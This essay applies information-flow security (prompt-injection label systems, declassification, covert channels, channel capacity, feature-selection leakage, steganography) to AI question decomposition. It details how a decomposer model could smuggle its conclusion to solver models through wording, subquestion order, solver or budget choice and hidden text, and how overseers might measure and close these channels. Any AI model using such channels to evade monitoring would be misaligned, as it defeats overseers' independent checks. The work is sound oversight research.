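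Testing gives only estimates, so a system that guarantees noninterference by design would be better. Some recent systems for AI agents guarantee it for information from a known source. One of the systems with the most thorough proofs is LLMbda, a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed to defend against *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads a text as data and obeys instructions hidden in it.

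LLMbda doesn't inspect texts for suspicious content. It attaches labels that record where each value came from, such as U for untrusted and S for secret, and carries them along as the program runs:

- A value that the program computes from labelled values gets all of their labels.
- A conversation with a model gets the labels of every message the program sends in it, and the model's reply gets the labels of the whole conversation. Nobody tries to work out which messages the model really used.
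- Inside a branch that depends on a secret, everything counts as secret. If the program tries to send a message to a public conversation from there, the run stops with an error. This blocks the leak in the three-line program.
- A program can clear a conversation, or make a temporary copy of it, ask something there and throw the copy away. It can also stop unless a value has acceptable labels, for instance before a payment.

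Garby and colleagues proved a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in this language, including programs that run code written by a model, and checked the proof by computer. If two starting points differ only in data whose labels an observer is not allowed to see, the distributions of what the observer sees at the end are the same, apart from differences due to runs that never finish. The statistical distance between the distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, so if those are 2 and 4 per cent, the distance is at most 0.03. The theorem treats the model as an arbitrary function from conversations to probabilities of replies, so it holds even for a model that is trying to leak data.

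Suppose a tester stores the correct answers to a set of questions in a file labeled S. If the decomposer's conversation includes the file, every subquestion the decomposer writes is also labeled S, and a check in front of the solvers can stop the run. Otherwise, the subquestions pass the check. By the theorem, replacing the right answers in the file with wrong ones could not change what reaches the solvers, except through unfinished runs. This is text-level noninterference with the stored answer key in place of b.

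Labels can also enforce the condition that the step from text to outcomes relies on, which is that each solver starts in an empty conversation and receives only z. The decomposer's private notes and the other solvers' answers then can't influence that solver. A program that enforces this with labels gives a much firmer guarantee than an instruction in a prompt.

The guarantee also rules out harmless uses of a secret, because labels can't distinguish them from harmful ones. In SCOPE-RL, the training method that shows its decomposer the correct answer, every subproblem would get the label S, and a strict check would stop all of them, including any that gave nothing away. Agents have a similar problem with untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on a set of banking tasks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on. In *SPA*, Girrens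 and Wang (2026) report a fall from 53 to 29 per cent for their own label-tracking agent on a wider set of tasks, mainly because it rejected plans in which an important action depended on outside data.

Garby and colleagues' agent completed 36 of 48 runs with enforcement on. It partly avoids the problem with an explicit override that relabels chosen untrusted data as trusted. In one example, the override lets an agent use a category read from an untrusted email if the category is one of a few known tags. With n tags, an attacker can then pass on at most log₂ n bits. This limit is sensible for emails but would not help against a hidden answer, because a yes-or-no conclusion needs only one bit. Most such systems also tolerate the leak through unfinished runs because it is so small, but it too would be enough to reveal a yes-or-no answer.

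### A conclusion that comes from permitted data

A stored answer key has a source to label, whereas a decomposer's own conclusion usually doesn't. The difficulty follows from the way labels work:

1. The decomposer has to read the question, and its subquestions have to depend on the question. The question must therefore be low.
2. The decomposer works out an answer from the question and from what it learned in training. It opens no secret file. What it learned is part of the model, which LLMbda treats as a fixed function and not as labelled data.
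3. The decomposer's reply gets the labels of its conversation. The conversation contains only low messages, so the conclusion is low as soon as the decomposer writes it.
4. Low text may go to a solver. "In what year did Paramore, the older of the two bands, form?" passes every check.

The theorem still holds. It compares runs that start from different secret data, and here there is no secret data to vary.

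Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer labels the question secret (S), every subquestion also becomes secret and none can reach a solver. The overseer could instead ask the decomposer to state its conclusion first, and label only that statement S. If the decomposer then writes its subquestions in the same conversation, they all get the label S and are blocked too. If it writes them in a fresh conversation without the statement, they pass, but that conversation must contain the question, from which the decomposer can work out the conclusion again. Labeling the statement is therefore enough only if the decomposer can't rederive the conclusion.

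In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer listed this limit, the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, among the problems their approach did not address. Most recent systems also leave it out, which is reasonable given their purpose. Girrens and Wang trust the user's request and let the planner see it, and they exclude "alignment failures that arise independently of information flow". Their attacker is an outsider who plants text in a web page or a tool, whereas in a decomposition the suspect is the planner.

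Attacks that work through the meaning of permitted text can succeed even in these systems' own field. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had used its override to treat the file as trusted. Without the override, the attack failed, but so did the user's legitimate request. Garby and colleagues regard such attacks as out of scope for this kind of defence, because blocking them without also blocking legitimate requests would require judging what the file means.

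One could add such a judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines labels with a separate model that receives the protected records and a proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. For a decomposition, the protected record would be the decomposer's conclusion, which somebody would first have to obtain. The test would also be too strict, because it would reject a question about when The Shins formed for being related in meaning to the conclusion that they are the older band. The separate model would need a rule for which connections to allow, and a noninterference theorem about labels would not cover its mistakes.

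Planting a conclusion, as in the coin-toss example, would supply b. But a decomposer could then satisfy the text-level property by ignoring the planted conclusion and writing its own into every subquestion. Its text would have exactly the same distribution for every b, and each solver would still receive an answer.

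## Separating permitted help from a forbidden answer

Text-level noninterference is also too strict, because it rejects decomposers that give honest help. Suppose a decomposer suspects that Paramore is the older band because it remembers The Shins only from the mid-2000s. It might sensibly add a subquestion about whether The Shins had played earlier under another name, which a decomposer without this suspicion would probably not include. The subquestion hints at the decomposer's belief, so the strict rule counts it as a violation, even though it could also correct that belief.

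Ordinary software has this problem too. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give examples of useful programs that noninterference rejects. One publishes the average of a list of secret salaries, and another checks passwords, so a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Such programs need a stated exception, called a declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands classify these exceptions by what a system releases, who releases it, and where in the system and when the release happens.

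| | Example from software | Possible rule for the two bands |
|---|---|---|
| What | At most four digits of a card number | The facts that matter, but not how they compare |
| Who | Only the owner named in the data's label may release it | The overseer, not the decomposer, draws up the list of permitted facts |
| Where | Only a designated part of the program may release it | Only the wording of the subquestions may carry the facts, not their order or number |
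| When | A software key, after the buyer has paid | The comparison, after both solvers have answered |

A rule about only one of these can be easy to get around. If a rule lets a shop log four digits of a card number at each purchase, an attacker who chooses which four can collect the whole number over several purchases.

### A policy for the two bands

For the question about The Shins and Paramore, the decomposer may reveal:

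- the names of the two bands
- that the year each band formed matters, and what counts as forming if a band changed its name
- that the answer should be a year.

It may not reveal:

- which band it takes to be older
- its own estimate of either year, or how sure it is of that estimate.

No choice of wording, order, number or routing may depend on anything in the second list.

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers formalize permissions of this kind. The programmer marks certain expressions as "escape hatches", whose values the program may release. Whenever two starting states look alike to an observer and each escape hatch has the same value in both, *delimited release* requires the program's results to look alike to that observer too. For a program without escape hatches, this is ordinary noninterference.

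The definition needs a small change for a decomposer, whose output is random. Let s be everything the decomposer knows and believes about question q, and let r(s) be the part it may reveal. Then

P(z | q, s) = P(z | q, s′) whenever r(s) = r(s′).

The neutral split passes, but the loaded split fails because a decomposer with the same list of relevant facts and the opposite belief would not have written it.

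Sabelfeld and Myers designed delimited release to stop programs from abusing a permission. Suppose a program may publish the average of two salaries. The average is 2.5 whether Ann earns 2 and Bob 3 or the other way round, so the program must publish the same figure in both cases. If it first overwrites Bob's salary with Ann's, the average it publishes is Ann's salary, which is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. Delimited release rejects this program because the permission covers only the average of the original salaries.

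A decomposer could similarly abuse its permission by reaching a conclusion first and then choosing which facts count as relevant to support it. If it favours The Shins, it might ask when each band formed, and if it favours Paramore, it might ask when each band released its first album. Both facts bear on the question, so neither decomposition looks suspicious. Rejecting such a decomposition would require a list of the facts the decomposer considered relevant before it reached a conclusion, and a language model has no variable that stores such a list. It is therefore safer for the overseer or a separate model to draw up the list.

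A policy can also permit more than its author intended. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a program may release a value from which the secret can be recovered, the definition also lets it release the secret itself. For example, a policy might let a decomposer name the fact that settles the question. If the question is whether the Fermat number 2^32 + 1 is prime, that fact is its divisibility by 641, so the policy would also let the decomposer reveal that the number is composite.

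### Defining "nothing more" by simulation

Even with a policy, a tester needs a way to decide whether a particular decomposition reveals more than it should. Cryptographers faced a similar problem when they tried to define an encrypted message that reveals nothing. Their definition compares someone who sees the encrypted message with someone who sees only its length. The encryption reveals nothing if the second person can work out anything the first can, almost as often. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that the definition can't require an eavesdropper to know nothing about the message, because the eavesdropper may already know that it is in English.

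To prove that a scheme meets this definition, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, which has no access to the message. It gives the eavesdropper an encryption of a row of zeros as long as the message. If the eavesdropper did noticeably worse with this fake than with the real encryption, that difference could be used to tell the two apart, which a good scheme makes infeasible.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines *zero-knowledge* proofs as those that convey nothing except that the statement is true. Showing a round trip through every point in a network, for example, proves that such a trip exists but reveals much more than that, so the proof is not zero-knowledge. Lindell describes a similar definition for computations that several parties carry out together. A simulator given only a party's own input and output must be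 able to produce whatever that party sees during the computation.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, use simulation to define what a program may release. They compare a real attacker, who can read all of the program's public variables, with an ideal attacker, who has less access. A program is secure if, for every real attacker, some ideal attacker could produce the same observable behaviour, including the same leaked values. Choosing a policy then means choosing what the ideal attackers can do:

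- If they can read nothing and change nothing, the definition amounts to noninterference.
- If they learn only the last four digits of a card number, the program may release those digits and nothing else about the number.
- If each of them can read one of two secrets but none can read both, the program may release either secret but not both. Sabelfeld and Myers's original definition could not express this policy.

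The last policy would suit the two-band example in later rounds. A follow-up subquestion may need to include one of the dates, but giving a solver both would reveal the answer to the original question.

The definition depends on what an attacker gains, not on which variables it reads. In one of Kanniwadi and Myers's examples, a real attacker reads and leaks a variable that always contains 42. An ideal attacker with no access to the variable can also output 42, so the program is secure. Similarly, if a decomposer calls Paramore the older band only because the user's question did, anyone who has read the question could write the same subquestion.

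Kanniwadi and Myers checked their proofs by computer. Their theorems cover programs that make no random choices, so they don't apply directly to a language model. The cryptographic definitions do allow for randomness, because they compare probabilities.

### The blind decomposer

In a test of decompositions, the simulator is a *blind decomposer*, which has the question and any permitted information but not the conclusion. A decomposition passes if a blind decomposer could have written it.

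A blind decomposer could write almost anything by luck, so the criterion has to compare probabilities. Let z be a decomposition by a decomposer with conclusion b, let z′ be one by the blind decomposer, and let r be the permitted information. Let T be a check that outputs 1 or 0. The decomposer passes if

|P(T(q, r, b, z) = 1) − P(T(q, r, b, z′) = 1)| ≤ ε

for every question, every conclusion and every check in an agreed set, where ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate.

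The check needs both b and the text as inputs. Suppose a decomposer always calls its favoured band the older one, while the blind decomposer picks a band at random to call older. If the decomposer favours each band in half of its runs, the texts alone don't distinguish the two decomposers. But a check that outputs 1 whenever the text agrees with b will output 1 for all of the decomposer's texts and only half of the blind decomposer's, a difference of 0.5.

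The blind decomposer's prompt must leave out b, and the blind decomposer must also be unable to work out the conclusion itself. Otherwise, a copy of the decomposer that isn't given b could still conclude that Paramore is older and write the same loaded split, which would then pass the test. Text-level noninterference missed this case, in which a decomposer ignores the planted conclusion and conveys its own. A blind decomposer that can't answer the question exposes it, because it would match the decomposer's conclusion only as often as a guess would.

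### How to make a decomposer blind

One option is to ask a weaker model the original yes-or-no questions and keep only those on which its answers match the decomposer's about half the time. Agreement is a better measure than accuracy because both models may give the same wrong answer. This method suits difficult questions better than easy ones, since even a small model may correctly answer that The Shins formed before Paramore.

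The other option is to use the same model but hide details of the question. "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" becomes "Was band A formed before band B?" The model writes sub-questions about when each band formed, and a program puts the names back to produce the neutral split. The model can still split the question, but without the names it has no basis for favoring either answer.

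Placeholders also work over several rounds. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had their decomposer use them for answers it didn't have yet. In one example from their prompt, the decomposer asks which basketball player holds the scoring record, and then who the wife of "answer 1" is. A program could fill in the name when the solver replies, so the blind decomposer would never need to see it.

Hiding details can also remove legitimate help. If "Is 2^32 + 1 prime?" becomes "Is N prime?", the blind decomposer can't use Euler's theorem, which applies only to numbers of that form, so it would have to test far more candidate divisors. The tester could give it the theorem as permitted information, but would first have to know that the theorem was relevant.

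A decomposition can also pass without being useful. Another example in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' prompt breaks the question of whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States into a single subquestion that repeats it. A blind decomposer could easily have written that subquestion.

### Skill or leakage?

The most serious objection to this criterion is that blind decomposers write worse splits. A decomposer that understands the subject will choose better subquestions and word them more clearly, so a check may distinguish its splits from a blind decomposer's even if they don't reveal the answer.

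Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results suggest that withholding information reduces accuracy. Their model got 85.6 per cent of the original questions right when it wrote and answered its subquestions in one context, but 81.8 per cent when it answered each subquestion in a separate context. They withheld the original question from the solvers rather than the conclusion from the decomposer, so this is only indirect evidence about blind decomposers. They also found that the decomposer sometimes failed to write subquestions that made sense on their own, and a decomposer given only placeholders might well fail more often.

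The best reply is that skill should show whichever conclusion the decomposer has reached, whereas a leak changes with the conclusion. A tester should therefore compare decompositions written under opposite conclusions with each other, as well as with the blind decomposer's. Suppose three features appear at these rates:

| Feature of the decomposition | Blind decomposer | Decomposer favours The Shins | Decomposer favours Paramore |
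|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what counts as forming | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Calls Paramore "the older of the two bands" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Asks whether The Shins had an earlier name | 5% | 5% | 60% |

The explanation of what counts as "forming" clearly distinguishes the decomposer from the blind decomposer, with a difference of 0.6. But it is equally common under both conclusions, so a solver can't infer from it alone which band the decomposer favours, and the tester can attribute it to skill. The phrase about Paramore is a leak because it appears under only one conclusion and doesn't help a solver find a date.

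This comparison needs decompositions of the same question under both conclusions. If the decomposer always reaches the same conclusion, even when the tester gives it another, the tester can only compare it with the blind decomposer. The tester can then narrow the gap in skill by giving the blind decomposer the list of relevant facts, so that it chooses only the wording, but any remaining difference could still be due to skill.

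The subquestion about an earlier name is harder to judge, even with all three columns. It depends on the conclusion, as a leak does, but it also improves the split, because the answer might show that The Shins are older than the decomposer thought. A rule permitting any subquestion whose correct answer would expose a mistaken conclusion would allow this question and the one about 641, but it would also allow "The Shins came along a few years after Paramore. In what year did they form?", because the correct answer, 1996, exposes the mistake just as well. Comparing the texts of decompositions cannot show whether the solver still gives the correct answer after reading the hint, which is what matters.

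## Covert channels between decomposer and solver

A tester who compares decompositions has to compare more than their wording. A decomposer could send the neutral split about The Shins and Paramore word for word and still reveal its answer about which band is older, for example by always putting the question about that band first. In computer security, such a path is called a covert channel, and the field has methods for finding, measuring and closing these channels.

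### Paths that nobody meant for communication

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term "covert channel". The confinement problem is how to run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Leaks usually leave no evidence, unlike mistakes, which show up in the program's outputs. Even if the program can't use files or messages, it could encode data in the amount it charges, because its owner has to receive a copy of the bill. It could also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, a pattern another program could read from changes in the computer's performance.

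Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels like the last one, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". The bill is a legitimate channel that the program misuses. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen describes a later usage that calls such misuse *information hiding*. Two parties are allowed to talk only about certain subjects, and they smuggle in something else. A decomposer is allowed to write to solvers, so disguising its conclusion in the wording of its subquestions would be information hiding, while signalling through their order or timing would use a covert channel.

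If a covert channel carries the decomposer's conclusion to the solver, the solver's answer no longer counts as independent evidence. That is the harm to an overseer, who, unlike Lampson's customer, has no need to keep the conclusion secret. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, applies the same analysis to harm of this kind. In one example, a program that prints a company's cheques should take input only from trusted users, but a covert channel lets an untrusted user influence who gets paid.

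Lampson's remedy was *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list. In a decomposition, the overseer's software would fix the number and order of the subquestions, the length limits and the sending times. This works only if the overseer knows every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

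### Listing what the decomposer can change

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) made the search for covert channels more systematic. The analyst makes a table with a row for every attribute of a shared resource and a column for every operation. An M marks an operation that can modify the attribute, and an R marks one that refers to it. In Kemmerer's sample system, the row for whether a file is locked has an M under the operations that lock and unlock it, and an R under the operation that reports its status. One program can therefore send another a bit by locking a file or leaving it unlocked.

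Kemmerer gives four minimum conditions for a channel of this kind:

1. The sender and the receiver both have access to the same attribute.
2. The sender can make it change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two have some way to start and to keep in step.

The table is enough to decide the first three. For the fourth, someone has to think of a way to use the channel, which Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight into the system. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock.

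Here is a version of the table for a decomposition:

| Attribute | How the decomposer modifies it (M) | When a solver can observe it (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Writes the subquestion | Always |
| Number of subquestions | Adds or drops some | If it receives several at once, or a label such as "2 of 5" |
| Order | Rearranges the list | If it receives several at once, or a position number |
| Choice of solver | Names a model or a role | If its instructions differ from those of other solvers |
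| Token budget (maximum length of an answer) | Sets the limit | If its prompt states the limit |
| Shared files | Creates, renames or edits a file | If it can open or list the folder |
| Timing | Delays a subquestion | If it has a clock |

Strict isolation closes most of these channels. If a solver receives one unnumbered subquestion with standard instructions and a standard budget, and has no access to files or a clock, it can observe only the subquestion's wording.

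Kemmerer's third condition is too narrow for two of the rows, because the decomposer can influence an answer without the solver detecting anything. A decomposer that believes Paramore is older and can choose between two solvers could send the neutral question about The Shins to a small model that tends to say 2006. That model receives no hint, but its answer still depends on the decomposer's conclusion. Setting a token budget too small for careful work could have a similar effect. An analyst should therefore also ask whether each attribute could change a solver's answer, even if the solver can't observe it.

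Some channels run through an intermediate step. To find them, Kemmerer adds indirect references to the table. If an operation refers to an attribute, it also refers indirectly to whatever determined that attribute. In VeriMAP, for example, an executor sees only the error message, but the message depends on the test that the planner wrote, so the row for that test needs an R for the executor as well as an M for the planner.

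Kemmerer recommends repeating the analysis on the program code, because a description in English can't reveal every channel. For a system of language models, this means reading the code that assembles each prompt. A designer may describe the solvers as isolated while the code adds a job number to every prompt. Even then, the method only increases confidence that the list of channels is complete. The list also includes channels that no decomposer will use, so each entry is only a candidate for testing.

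### How much a channel can carry

A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to order five independent subquestions, so their order can carry up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Identifying one of four answer options takes only 2 bits. If one subquestion has to come first because the others depend on it, 24 orders remain, which can carry up to about 4.6 bits.

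A solver can receive the answer without seeing the whole list. A label such as "question 3 of 5" can carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a choice among four token budgets can carry 2 bits. Someone who could see how the decomposer assigned the five subquestions to three solvers could receive up to log₂ 3⁵, or about 7.9 bits. Several channels can operate at once, and Gligor's guide suggests adding their capacities to estimate the total.

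These figures assume that every signal arrives intact. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains how to allow for noise. The information that gets through is I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R), where S is the signal sent and R the signal received. The *channel capacity* is the largest value of I(S;R) that the sender can achieve by varying how often it sends each signal.

Suppose a channel carries one bit but flips it 10 per cent of the time. If the sender uses both signals equally often, the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty that remains is

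0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits,

so the capacity is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits per use. It is well below 0.9 because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong.

Noise can also affect only one of the signals. In the coin-toss example, the decomposer added its phrase about Paramore in only half of the runs in which it favoured Paramore, and this conveyed about 0.31 bits. The channel's capacity is slightly higher, at 0.32 bits, reached when the decomposer favours Paramore in 40 per cent of runs.

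A low-capacity channel can still leak a short message. Capacity describes the rate at which a sender can reliably transmit a very long message, whereas a yes-or-no conclusion is only one bit. If the channel has a 10 per cent error rate, a single use gives the solver a hint that matches the decomposer's conclusion nine times out of ten. If the decomposer sends the signal three times and the solver follows the majority, the match rate rises to 97.2 per cent, and with five signals it rises to 99.1 per cent.

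Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that has zero capacity but still leaks information. The first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The rate falls toward zero over time, but the first four bits arrive without error after 15 units. They propose judging a channel by how long a message it can leak, how accurately, and how quickly, as well as by its capacity.

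A slow covert channel can do more damage than a fast one if the secret it leaks is shorter. In an example from Gligor's guide, a system holding 10,000 classified satellite images leaks 10,000 bits per second, yet an hour of leaking would reveal less than 0.2 per cent of the images. In another system, a channel of just 0.1 bits per second would reveal a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. US guidelines of the time let developers ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second, but a decomposer could send a yes-or-no answer at that rate in ten seconds. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* uses the term *fixed-source* for systems that a small, fixed leak is enough to compromise, and it questions Shannon capacity as the usual measure. Decomposition is clearly such a system, so the overseer should compare the total number of bits available per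 question with the size of the answer, bearing in mind that even a fraction of a bit can shift an unsure solver.

### What fixed order, templates and rewording remove

Fixing the order is the simplest of these measures. If the overseer's software sorts the subquestions alphabetically, their order depends only on their wording, and its own capacity falls from 6.9 bits to zero. A random shuffle also works if the decomposer can't influence it. Neither method has a drawback when the subquestions are independent. When they aren't, the software can sort the subquestions within each round and release the next round once the answers have arrived. Sorting doesn't change the number of subquestions or their content, so the decomposer can still use both to pass information.

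Templates restrict how the decomposer can word its subquestions. If every question about a band's age has to read "When was the band [name] formed?", the decomposer can't add "the older of the two bands" or signal its conclusion by choosing between "When did" and "In what year did". Across five subquestions with two possible wordings each, that choice could carry 5 bits, and using one template for each kind of fact reduces this to zero. The decomposer still chooses which names and facts to ask about. Templates suit dates and quantities better than questions such as whether a historical source is reliable, where a useful subquestion often needs an explanation that can't be written in advance.

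For open questions, a separate model could reword each subquestion before a solver sees it. Wartime censors reworded messages by hand. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests the choice of word had mattered.

Rewording acts as noise, so its effect depends on how unpredictable it is. Take the code in which "When did" means yes and "In what year did" means no:

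| What the rewording model does | Capacity left in this choice |
|---|---|
| Swaps the two phrases in 10 per cent of cases | 0.53 bits |
| Swaps them in 40 per cent of cases | 0.03 bits |
| Picks one at random, whatever the original said | 0 |
| Always writes "When did" | 0 |
| Always swaps them | 1 bit |

The last row shows that changing every subquestion isn't enough. If two wordings always become two other wordings, a solver that knows the rule can still tell them apart. The model has to turn different wordings with the same meaning into the same text, or choose between them at random. Even a small remaining effect matters because, as Lampson noted, a suitable code can send information reliably through any nonzero effect a program has on the system, although the rate may be very low. A long subquestion gives a decomposer many word choices in which to repeat a weak signal, and limiting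 the length of what a solver receives reduces that number.

Rewording a subquestion doesn't necessarily remove an explicit hint. A model asked to reword "Paramore, the older of the two bands" may correctly produce "Paramore, which formed first", which keeps the hint. To remove the phrase, the model would need a policy specifying which information to delete. It should also see only one subquestion at a time, without the original question, because otherwise it might work out the answer and add a hint of its own.

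Adding noise to a covert channel can also obstruct honest use. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which all users must agree to an update, so one of them can send a signal by refusing. Suppose there are 15 users, and the system makes each user refuse at random 10 per cent of the time. By their formulas, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest update then needs nearly five attempts on average. Rewording a subquestion can similarly make it less precise. If the new wording omits a careful explanation of what counts as forming a band, the solver may give the wrong date.

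### The choice of subquestions as a signal

Suppose the overseer now fixes the order, requires exactly five subquestions and offers a list of 20, all neutrally worded. The decomposer can still choose its five in 15,504 ways, so its choice can carry up to 13.9 bits. These measures leave that channel open, and closing it completely would mean taking the choice away from the decomposer.

Research on explaining image classifiers provides an example of such a signal. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two models together. A *selector* receives a whole image and picks out a few pixels, and a *predictor* classifies the image from those pixels alone. People then take the chosen pixels as an explanation of the classification. In a test of one such method on handwritten digits, the selector picked a single pixel out of 784. The predictor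 still classified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a model given the whole image.

One pixel contains very little information about a digit. The selector had recognised the digit itself and passed on the result through the position of the pixel it chose. To confirm this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels, so that it couldn't learn the signal. The evaluator was right only 11.4 per cent of the time when given the selector's choices, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy for another method, which chose more pixels, fell from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent in the same test, so its selections carried some evidence as well as a signal.

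Jethani and colleagues also proved that this is what the training objective favours. Their result has three conditions: the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as possible labels, and the selector pays a penalty that rises with the number of features it selects. The argument runs as follows:

1. The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the label.
2. It can use a different single feature to stand for each label.
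3. The predictor can learn this code, and then it predicts perfectly from which feature it receives, whatever that feature's value.
4. Any solution that selects more features pays a larger penalty and predicts no better.

The selector therefore never selects more than one feature at the optimum. If subquestions take the place of pixels, a decomposer could encode its choice among four answers by sending the solver one of four neutral subquestions. The proof assumes that the two models are trained together, so it doesn't show that a decomposer and a solver trained separately would share such a code.

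Jethani and colleagues also show that an explanation can omit a fact that decides which other facts matter. One of their examples is troponin, a measure of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death; otherwise, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can check the troponin itself and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can then infer from which one it receives whether the level was abnormal, and troponin never appears in the explanation. A decomposer could similarly decide that the troponin is abnormal and ask the solvers only about the heart scan. Every subanswer may then be correct even though no solver has checked the troponin level.

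#### A definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define when a selection gives away more than the selected values do. Let v be the values that the selector reveals, together with their positions, and y the label. There is no *label leakage* if

P(y | v) = P(y | v, this selector chose to reveal v)

for every possible selection. In other words, knowing which selector made the choice must not change the odds of any label. A parallel definition, *feature leakage*, covers information about the values that the selector left out.

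In their example, there are two hidden values, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum:

| Hidden values | What the selector reveals | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The first value is 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | The second value is 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | The second value is 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Someone who learns only that the first value is 1 should consider the labels 1 and 2 equally likely. But this selector reveals the first value only when both values are 1, so someone who knows that rule can be certain that the label is 2.

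Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it reveals. One pair of cases can therefore prove a leak. The first and third rows do so here, because the first value is 1 in both but the selector reveals it only in the first row. Showing there is no leak is much harder, because it requires ruling out every such pair.

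For a decomposition, the features are the answers to all the subquestions on the overseer's list, and the label is the final answer. The check is whether, given the subanswers, knowing that this decomposer chose these subquestions changes the odds of the final answer. As with Shannon information, the odds have to come from a collection of questions, since a single question has only one right answer.

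Suppose the question is which of two bands is older, and the decomposer asks only for the first band's date when it believes that band is older, and for both dates otherwise. If its beliefs are correct, it asks for one date when the bands formed in 1996 and 2004, and for both when they formed in 1996 and 1990. The first band's date is 1996 in both cases, but the decomposer stops after asking for it only in the first case. This pair shows the leak, because anyone who knows the decomposer's habit and receives only "1996" can tell that the first band is older.

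This definition is less strict about the question "Does 641 divide 4,294,967,297?" than text-level noninterference was. A correct "yes" proves that the number is composite no matter who chose the question, so the choice adds no information. But the definition takes the subanswer as given, which suits the recomposer better than the solver. The solver reads the subquestion before there is an answer, so it can still guess the answer from the choice of question. A decomposer that always names a factor when there is one also leaks when the number is prime. A single "no" would ordinarily prove very little, but in reply to this decomposer's question it would show that the number is prime.

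To prevent leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues make the selector work in steps. It starts without seeing any values and bases each choice only on those it has already revealed. A decomposer that first asks who composed *Fidelio* and then asks about Beethoven also works in steps, but a language model may know the later answers before it asks anything. The guarantee against leakage would apply only to a decomposer that lacked this knowledge, such as a blind one.

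#### Filling the gaps

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, instead try to hide which features the selector chose. Many earlier methods replace every unselected feature with a fixed value such as zero, and the pattern of replaced values can itself become a signal. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on sales of different drinks in warm and cold weather. A selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor then learns that a blank means warm.

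Hide&Seek instead fills the gaps with random, realistic values, so that the predictor can't easily tell a replacement from the original. Guaranteeing this would require each replacement to fit the values that remain. In the café example, the replacement sales figures would have to be plausible given the sales the predictor can see. Sampling such values is difficult, so Ellinson and colleagues draw each one from its feature's overall distribution. A predictor could notice unlikely combinations, but they found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features.

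Inventing subanswers would mislead a recomposer, so the overseer would instead have to add realistic subquestions and have solvers answer them. In the Fermat number example, the software could add 193, 257, 449 and 577 to the decomposer's 641 and send each to a separate solver. A solver given one of these at random has only a one-in-five chance of holding the decomposer's number, so it gains much less from guessing. This takes five divisions instead of one. The added numbers also have to be plausible. A solver would easily recognise 10 as a decoy, because an odd number can't be a multiple of 10.

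### The limits of inspecting the text

The decomposer usually still has some choice in how it words the subquestions, and there is a theoretical limit to how well an overseer can detect misuse of that choice by reading them carefully. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described the problem using two prisoners who want to plan an escape while a warden reads all their messages. They have to hide the plan in text that looks ordinary, a technique called *steganography*.

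Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), proved when this can be done without detection. Two conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

- *One-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most researchers believe so, and much of modern cryptography depends on it.
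- The sender can produce samples of ordinary messages that fit the conversation so far.

The prisoners also need a shared secret key, and ordinary messages have to be at least somewhat unpredictable. "Without detection" means that no warden with realistic computing power can tell messages with hidden content from ordinary ones noticeably better than by guessing. This holds even if the warden chose the hidden content and knows everything except the key, including the method and how probable every ordinary message is.

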